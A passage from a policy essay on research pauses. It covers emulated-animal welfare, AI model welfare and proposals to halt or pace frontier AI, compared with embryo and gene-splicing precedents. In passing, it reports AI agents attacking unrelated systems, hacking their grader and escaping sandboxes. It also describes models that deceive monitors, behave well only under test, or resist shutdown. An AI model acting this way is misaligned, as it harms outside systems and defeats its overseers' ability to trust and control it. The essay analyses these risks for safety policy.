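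The ordinary rules start to fail when the committee counts the animals. The laboratory has scanned one mouse, but it might run a ten-minute test 1,000 times from the same saved state. If the emulation can suffer, that adds up to about a week of pain, though no run would remember the earlier ones. The committee should therefore count runs rather than scans, and also count the time that passes for the mouse. If the emulation runs at 100 times normal speed and someone leaves it on for ten hours overnight, the mouse would spend almost six weeks in pain.

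A great advantage of Sandberg's principle is that it can rely on existing committees, rules and trained inspectors. It also gives a sensible answer for today's models. British law on animal experiments protects vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, but not flies, so under the principle nobody would need permission to run a simulated fly. People who think the law should protect living insects would have the same complaint about simulated ones.

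But the principle gives laboratories no reason to prefer emulated mice to living ones, even though living mice certainly suffer and emulated ones only might. If there is a 30% chance that the emulation feels pain, replacing 100 living mice with 100 equally long runs of the emulation would cut the expected suffering by 70%, while replacing them with 1,000 runs would triple it. A committee that treated the two kinds of mouse as identical would see no benefit in the first plan and would overestimate the harm of the second.

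Researchers who follow the principle may also assume too little. A faulty emulation could be in a worse state than any healthy animal, as Emma was in her psychotic phase, and comparing it with the original would not reveal this. The principle also doesn't cover software that has no original.

### What AI companies do now

Language models are the main example of software with no original. Their makers disagree publicly about how to treat them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said it is highly uncertain whether they have any moral status. In November 2025 it promised to preserve its publicly released models, even after retiring them, for at least as long as the company exists. In October 2026 it announced a ban, effective 12 November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), the rule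 covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research.

These measures do not halt any work. A company that thinks the chance of harm is real but small can easily adopt them as precautions and drop them if the worry proves mistaken. The exemption for research matters, though, because a developer's own tests and training could affect a model far more than rude customers do.

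Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) reports that he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to control. This is a claim about behaviour, so researchers could test it by training otherwise identical models with and without material that says their welfare matters. It is also separate from the claim about consciousness, because a model that feels nothing could still resist being switched off if it had learned to act as though it had interests.

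Bradley and Saad also see a conflict between controlling a system and attending to its interests. They think that controlling a system may wrong it, if it has interests, while Suleyman thinks that attending to its supposed interests may make it uncontrollable. Both positions favour not building such systems. Suleyman wrote in 2025 that companies should build AI for people and not "to be a person", and Bradley and Saad would delay systems that merit moral consideration. But Suleyman's proposal concerns how a system seems, so a company could follow it by training a model to deny having feelings, whether or not it had any.

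### Whether waiting would answer the question

Scientists can test theories of consciousness on people, who can report what they experience. In 2025 a large collaboration published an experiment in which supporters of two rival theories had agreed beforehand on what each predicted. The results contradicted parts of both. By 2050, such experiments may well identify which brain processes accompany pain. Researchers could then check whether an emulation reproduced those processes.

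Identifying the processes behind pain in mammals would not show whether those processes produce pain when a computer carries them out, because no one can get an independent report from the computer. Waiting could therefore narrow the question without settling it. A halt that lasts until scientists know whether software can suffer may never end, whereas one that lasts until they identify the processes in mammals has a recognisable end point.

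How much a pause would disrupt depends on what it covers. Nobody can emulate a mouse brain yet, so an agreement not to run a complete one without review would delay nothing today. As with mirror life, agreeing now would be less disruptive than agreeing later. Bradley and Saad add that people can think about emulations more fairly now, before anyone profits from ignoring their interests. A ban on everything that might be conscious could disrupt far more, because it could cover the language models that more than a billion people use.

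### What could play the part of 14 days

A working limit needs a line that an inspector can check. The table compares some candidates for emulations.

| Possible line | Could an inspector check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No complete emulation of a mammal without a licence | Yes, from the source of the brain map | Leaves out other animals that may suffer, such as octopuses |
| No more than a set share of a brain's neurons | Yes | A small part might be enough for pain, and most of a brain might not be |
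| Circuits for pain left out or silenced | Partly, by examining the model | Assumes we know which circuits matter |
| A maximum running time, measured in the animal's time and added up over all copies | Yes, if the computer keeps reliable logs | Says nothing about how bad each hour is |
| No conscious self-model, which Metzinger suggests as a red line | No | Nobody knows how to measure it |

Nobody can measure the line closest to the moral concern, as the Warnock committee also found. The most practical choice would be to require a licence for complete mammal emulations, with a limit on total running time. This would be a compromise, like the 14-day limit on embryo research, and would have to change if scientists learned more about pain in other animals.

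None of these lines works well for language models. They have no species, and we can infer little about whether they feel anything from their number of artificial neurons. A test based on what they say is no better, because they learned to talk about feelings from text that people wrote.

### Who could enforce it

Making a brain map costs much more than using one. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping costs about $100 per neuron in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping a mouse brain, which has some 70 million neurons, would cost about $7 billion. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A few large funders could therefore attach conditions to any project that maps a whole mammal brain, and most researchers would have to accept them.

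That control disappears after publication. Within weeks of the male fly map's release, hobbyists had connected it to video games. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) counted hundreds of demonstrations, including a fly that lives on a computer desktop. Webb felt uneasy about them, but thought the fly was unlikely to be sentient and did not want the experiments to stop. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that in most of the demonstrations whose code was available, signals did not really run from the senses through the brain to movement. In the Beat Saber demonstration, the fly had been trained on a single song and hardly used its vision.

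These flies are no cause for alarm, but a mouse model could spread in the same way. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse model would need one to two terabytes of memory, which four to seven of the largest AI chips could hold. A funder that wants any say over how people use a mammal's brain map has to set the terms before releasing the data. It could, for example, publish the map in sections and give the complete version only to licensed laboratories. Such limits would hurt neuroscience, which has advanced quickly because laboratories share their maps.

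### Where the comparison with embryos fails

A limit in days suits embryos because they all develop at about the same rate. Day 14 comes before any nervous system forms, so the limit roughly tracks what people care about. An emulation of an adult brain is fully developed from the start. Elapsed time is also a poor guide because an emulation running at a thousand times normal speed would go through about 38 years of brain activity in 14 days.

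The number of embryos is also limited because each one needs an egg from a donor, whereas anyone with a working emulation could quickly make many copies. A regulator can tolerate a few violations of an embryo limit because each involves only one embryo. But a single stolen copy of an emulation could lead to more suffering than all the licensed experiments combined, and, like an escaped virus, it could not be recalled.

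Being able to pause an emulation makes some decisions easier. Clinics can freeze an embryo in its first week, but a researcher who reaches day 14 has to destroy it. A laboratory that begins to suspect its emulated mouse is suffering can save the file, stop the run, and wait for better evidence without killing anything. A rule could require this whenever the emulation shows unplanned signs of distress. The rule would place little burden on researchers and preserve the option of restarting.

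An emulated person could also ask for the experiment to stop. An embryo cannot object, and a language model's objection may only repeat its training. If an emulation had learned to speak as its donor did, and not from a company's training data, its objection would be much better evidence of what it experiences. Anyone planning to run one would need to decide beforehand whether such a request ends the experiment, and who outside the laboratory would be told about it.

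## Applying the steps to advanced AI

A halt on emulating whole mouse brains would stop work that nobody can do yet, but advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and their successors, is already a huge industry. Some people worry that companies might mistreat these models, but most calls to slow the work concern the harm the models might do to people. Campaigners outside the leading companies made the early calls, and by late 2026 the heads of several of those companies were making them too.

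### From the Asilomar principles to the pause letter

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, invited AI researchers, entrepreneurs and academics to Asilomar, where they produced 23 voluntary principles. Under one, developers would cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and under another they would keep strict controls on any system that could repeatedly improve itself. None required anyone to stop work. Blue and Hogan argue that many of the principles were too vague to guide anybody. For example, one principle was that researchers and policymakers should have "healthy" exchanges, with no explanation of what "healthy" meant.

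The gene-splicing moratorium had given scientists time to meet and write rules. With AI, the principles came first, and the institute called for a halt only in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. Its open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months while experts wrote shared safety protocols, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*.

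No leading company announced a pause, and Musk launched a new AI company that year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5.

Altman had a point about the pause letter's lack of technical detail. OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4, so a rival could not tell whether its own next model would be "more powerful". Most of the people who would have had to stop also did not sign the letter, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By contrast, the signers of the 1974 Berg letter included several of the scientists best placed to do the experiments it asked researchers to postpone.

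In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the statement. It avoided one weakness of the 2023 letter because it would not have required anyone to stop using or improving existing models. But it did not specify which training runs would count as attempts at superintelligence, and companies continued developing AI.

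### What changed in 2026

By mid-2026, AI models were doing a growing share of the research that produces new models. If this continues, each generation could help build a stronger one in less time, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Anthropic signed it. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that the list was still growing at the end of the month.

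The employees wanted the ability to slow down in case it became necessary. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down had become necessary. His reasons were the speed of progress since the summer and an incident involving a swarm of OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. The agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

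Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls this "pacing" and says it does not mean halting. It would still be a deliberate delay, but a much milder one than the 2023 letter proposed.

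Companies have also stopped work on their own initiative. In late September OpenAI said it was pausing training for a second time, after its agents again escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running them safely. In November the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The article drew on more than two dozen sources, so the concern extends beyond a few dissidents, but it can't show what share of employees agree.

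### Which questions a pause could answer

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so studying them would have revealed little about dangerous AI. Current models misbehave in informative ways, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

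Economists distinguish between learning while you wait and learning only by going ahead. In 2023 researchers mostly had to build stronger models to find out how such models would behave, but now they can learn a good deal from existing models.

| Open question | What researchers could do during a pause | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Why do models pursue goals that nobody gave them? | Retrain copies of existing models without suspect exercises and compare their behaviour | Whether stronger models go wrong for the same reasons |
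| Would anyone notice a model misbehaving? | Have testers try to get models past the monitoring systems | Whether a stronger model could find a way that the testers missed |
| How much does AI speed up AI research? | Measure how much of the work models do, and what it achieves | The effect of models that nobody has built |
| Will people use models for cyberattacks or biological weapons? | Test what models can do and how well their safeguards hold | What attackers will try |
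| Who should control AI, and who should bear the losses from it? | Little, though the public would have more time to debate it | Most of the disagreement |

The retraining experiment is the closest counterpart to feeding altered bacteria to mice. In reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, a model attempts exercises and a program rewards the successful attempts. A flawed program may reward cheating. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, states that Anthropic has thousands of these exercises and that there is evidence flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Researchers could repair the exercises, retrain a copy of the model and see whether the cheating stops.

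Some of the most useful research on the hazard requires training models, so a pause on all training would forbid it. A sensible pause would exempt experiments on models no stronger than existing ones.

Even a successful experiment would leave uncertainty about cases it did not test. The polyoma result came from one virus in one kind of bacterium, and biologists had to judge how far it applied to others. AI researchers face a harder version of this problem because they have not yet built the systems they most need to understand. A model that can recognise a test might also behave well only during the test. Researchers can therefore use a pause to learn much more about whether the next model is likely to be safe than about whether superintelligence would be.

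### Why a limit on computation no longer works well

Governments have usually set thresholds for AI rules by the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as additions). The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, while an American framework for controlling AI exports, since withdrawn, used 10^26 (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). These rules impose duties on developers without forbidding training, but a halt could use the same kind of threshold.

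Such a threshold is precise, and an inspector could estimate the computation from the number of chips and how long they ran. But the same amount of computation produces more capable models every year. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better methods account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the state of the art (reported in 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). A halt on training above that threshold would not have applied to most of those models.

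If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year (an invented figure), a model that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 next year and about 3 × 10^25 the year after. It would then fall below the American threshold while being just as dangerous.

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out another problem with the rules, which often leave out the training methods behind much of developers' current progress. When European officials drafted the AI Act, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, took 90 to 99% of the computation. Developers now rely more on later stages of training and on training models on other models' output.

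A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028, and many of them will be far less capable than the best. The 14-day limit on embryo culture has lasted because embryos, unlike AI, develop at about the same rate every decade.

### Limits on learning, release and internal use

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower loss generally means a stronger model, so laboratories would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures what a model has learned, regardless of how much computation its training took.

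Kaplan replied with three objections. The main one is that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Developers could also raise the loss without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model that never used the letter Z could still be extremely capable, though it would predict ordinary text less well. Kaplan still worries that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, the stage more likely to teach models to cheat. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites Anthropic's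 reply that companies could also spend the pause finding better ways to train.

These are good reasons not to rely on pretraining loss alone, though Pachocki had not proposed doing so. Larsen and colleagues think a limit would help, but less than other ways of slowing down. Kaplan would also track finished models' overall ability, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

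| What the limit applies to | Could an outsider check it? | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | Roughly, from chips and running time | Strong models that took little computation |
| Pretraining loss | Only with access to the model and an agreed test | Later training, and deliberately worsened scores |
| A finished model's abilities | Yes, with access, unless the model hides them | Accidents during training |
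| Public release | Easily | Everything that happens inside the company |
| Use of AI for AI research | Only from inside the company | Risks from models doing other work |

A ban on release would be the easiest to enforce, and it would prevent some irreversible mistakes, since nobody can recall a model once its files are public. But OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems without the public release of a new model. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Its own figures include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and the latest was clearly stronger than anything it sold.

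The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would close this gap by requiring companies to make a model public before using it for AI research. In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) understood the motive but feared that the incentives would be "too perverse". For example, a company could release a dangerous model just to be allowed to use it for research. Reviewing internal use directly would avoid this problem but would require much closer inspection than any biology laboratory has had to accept for a computer program.

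### Who could impose a halt

Researchers in 1974 could agree among themselves to stop, but competing companies that do so may break the law. On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. According to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs would accept each company slowing by itself but object to rivals doing it together, because subscribers would get worse products than under competition.

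Public expressions of support fall far short of a contract, so the suit may fail. But it shows that companies must choose between slowing down alone, which is legally safe but may lose them customers, and slowing down together, which keeps their customers but risks a lawsuit. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman said that companies need not wait for one to start work on safety, and President Trump rejected calls for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

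The government chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed but said it was only a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

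In December the companies each agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Many biological halts never had deadlines this clear, but these deadlines are for setting up oversight, and the reported terms don't identify any result that would require a company to stop training. The accord is also nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By contrast, the NIH issued guidelines in 1976, after Asilomar, that researchers had to follow if they wanted its grants.

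A legislature could go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Two AI bills, AB 1 and SB 27, appeared in California on 7 December. Mowshowitz endorsed both but warned that SB 27 in particular needed work. Federal action looks less likely, since the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

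The administration could still reduce the legal risk without a new law. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, is one of the task force's two leaders. The commission could publish the kinds of safety agreement it would not challenge. Private plaintiffs could still sue, but companies would know better what they could safely discuss.

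### How a halt would end

The pause proposed in the 2023 letter had a minimum length and a task, writing safety protocols, but no body to decide whether the protocols were good enough. The 2025 statement sets two conditions but also does not specify who would decide whether they had been met. "Broad scientific consensus" on safety has the same weakness as the "broad societal consensus" that the 2015 genome-editing summit asked for. A company could declare that consensus exists, and opponents could always dispute this by citing a distinguished scientist who disagrees.

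Pachocki's idea of a monitoring milestone is more promising because researchers could test for it. A halt might end, for instance, if independent testers tried 1,000 times to get a model's harmful actions past its monitors and succeeded fewer than five times. Those numbers are invented, and experts would have to debate the right ones. Testers would also need to repeat the test for each stronger model, so the process would be more like licensing one step at a time than lifting a moratorium.

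Someone outside the companies has to judge the result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried something similar. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff got extensive access to the company to judge how much AI was speeding up research there. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

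The public therefore had to trust METR in a way that readers of the polyoma experiments did not have to trust the NIH's scientists. One remedy would be for a government body with security clearance to check the redacted evidence. Another would be to require companies to publish a few numbers agreed in advance. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power between uses.

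The halt also needs a rule for what happens if the evaluators never reach a decision. Continuing the halt is the safer default for training that could lead to an irreversible disaster, but a company's rivals could then prolong it by disputing every test. A named body with its own budget and a fixed date to report would make a prolonged halt less likely, as it would have for IVF research in 1980.

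### How far biotechnology is a guide

The most obvious difference is that most gene-splicing laboratories depended on public grants, whereas AI companies rely on investors and customers, so no single funder could stop them by withholding money. Harvard International Review adds that researchers in the 1970s mostly worked together across universities, while AI developers keep their methods secret from rivals. Berg learned what other laboratories were planning because they telephoned to ask for materials, but an AI company planning a risky training run has no reason to tell its competitors.

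The rivalry also involves governments. No country expected gene splicing to decide who would dominate the world, but many officials in Washington talk about AI in those terms. And much of what researchers know about the hazards came from building the systems. If everyone had stopped at GPT-4, the world would have avoided the danger from today's agents, but researchers would not have seen how those agents fail.

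In other respects AI should be easier to restrain than embryo editing. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and six signatures covered most of the leading American developers and their main chip supplier. Training these models requires huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few firms can make. Governments already restrict exports of these chips, so control over the chip supply could partly replace the missing funder. A training run on tens of thousands of chips is also much harder to hide than an edited embryo.

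These advantages may not last. The figures on computation suggest that developers will need fewer chips to reach a given level of ability, and Kumar and Manning expect many more models to exceed today's thresholds. Governments that want to enforce a halt through the chip supply have more power to do so now than they will have later.

Insiders have warned about advanced AI, as they did about gene splicing and mirror life. As in those cases, their warning deserves attention because they know the work and have something to lose. Berg postponed the experiment that had caused concern before asking anyone else to stop, and the scientists who had hoped to build mirror bacteria gave up that goal. Most of the employees who signed the July statement, by contrast, have presumably continued to build stronger models. Their explanation, that stopping alone would achieve little, is reasonable, but outsiders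 can't easily distinguish it from a convenient excuse.

### Whether Asilomar language serves the industry

Critics of Asilomar say it let scientists choose which question to ask, and Blue and Hogan extend this criticism to AI. They argue that the 2017 principles drew attention to the distant future, limited public involvement and strengthened the industry's control over its own regulation. The participants treated the arrival of superintelligence as more or less settled and discussed how to manage it.

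Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes the 2026 proposals more directly. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing everyone down. An agreement that froze the companies in their current order would suit the leader well. Amodei gives this suspicion some support by promising in his essay that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

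A self-interested proposal can still be right, as the gene-therapy companies' call for a moratorium on heritable editing may have been. The better response to Karpf's complaint is to change who sets the terms. A board of residents like the one in Cambridge in 1976 could consider which AI risks the public should accept. But it would need more than the Cambridge board had, including a legal right to see evidence that companies would prefer to redact.

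### What each side takes from the precedents

People who want AI development to stop can cite the precedent of mirror life, where scientists agreed to hold off before anyone could build mirror bacteria. Superintelligence does not appear to exist yet either, and its escape might be just as irreversible. The comparison is weaker when it comes to benefits. Mirror bacteria have almost no use that chemistry can't match, so an uncertain warning was enough to justify giving them up. Advanced AI may have enormous benefits, so the case for a halt needs a higher probability of disaster, or a more severe one. Many supporters of a halt accept this requirement because they think the disaster could kill everyone.

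Conditional slowing, which Amodei, Pachocki and Kaplan support in different versions, resembles the scheme that ended the gene-splicing moratorium, under which scientists could do riskier work once they had better containment. But a more capable model may defeat safeguards that held its predecessor, whereas a weakened bacterium didn't get better at escaping as research advanced. Safeguards for AI may also be less independent of one another than the Asilomar organisers' barriers were, since a model clever enough to escape its sandbox may also be able to deceive the monitoring system. The precedent supports matching safeguards to danger, but it doesn't show that adequate safeguards will be available.

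Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan defended another approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast its effects arrive. They therefore prioritise institutional reform and societal resilience over limits on development. The history of gene splicing after 1975 fits this view fairly well, since safety committees, local laws and hazard tests did far more to control the risks than the seven-month halt did. But those institutions had years to develop, and the organisms turned out to pose little danger. Resilience is a good defence against harms that build up gradually or that people can repair. It would help less against a swarm of AI agents that spread through the internet in a few days, unless someone had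 strengthened the defences beforehand.

The remaining opponents of a pause emphasise the harm that delay would do. Amodei shares part of this view. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he suggests in the first essay that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Pinker makes the same argument about medical research. As a rough calculation, about 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lose 30 million lives. Since about 8 billion people are alive, a year's pause would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

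Whether a pause would be worthwhile depends on how much the research would reduce the risk and how much of the danger would come from developers who kept going. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% and a year of research would cut it to 9%. If every developer paused, that one-point reduction would easily justify the delay. If developers who ignored the pause would cause 70% of the danger anyway, the reduction would be only 0.3 points, and the pause would no longer be worthwhile. It would be worthwhile again if those developers also delivered most of the cures on time, since the pause would then delay fewer cures. Kapoor and colleagues' argument also strengthens the case for a pause, because if hospitals and regulators need years to adopt new treatments, delaying the models by a year may delay the treatments by less.

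People who fear losing the lead to China can cite the American stem-cell bar of 2001, which set American research back for a few years and shows that a country can fall behind by stopping alone. But American output recovered, and the countries that moved ahead were mostly friendly. The 1972 treaty on biological weapons, which some governments signed and then violated, is a closer precedent. Those violations are a good reason to insist on verification, which Amodei's plan includes, but a weaker reason to reject any agreement.

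In his November essay, Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But in his September essay, he says that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Democratic countries can take that time alone only if they are more than a year or two ahead. Otherwise, they need export controls that slow their rivals enough to make up the difference, or an agreement that those rivals will keep.
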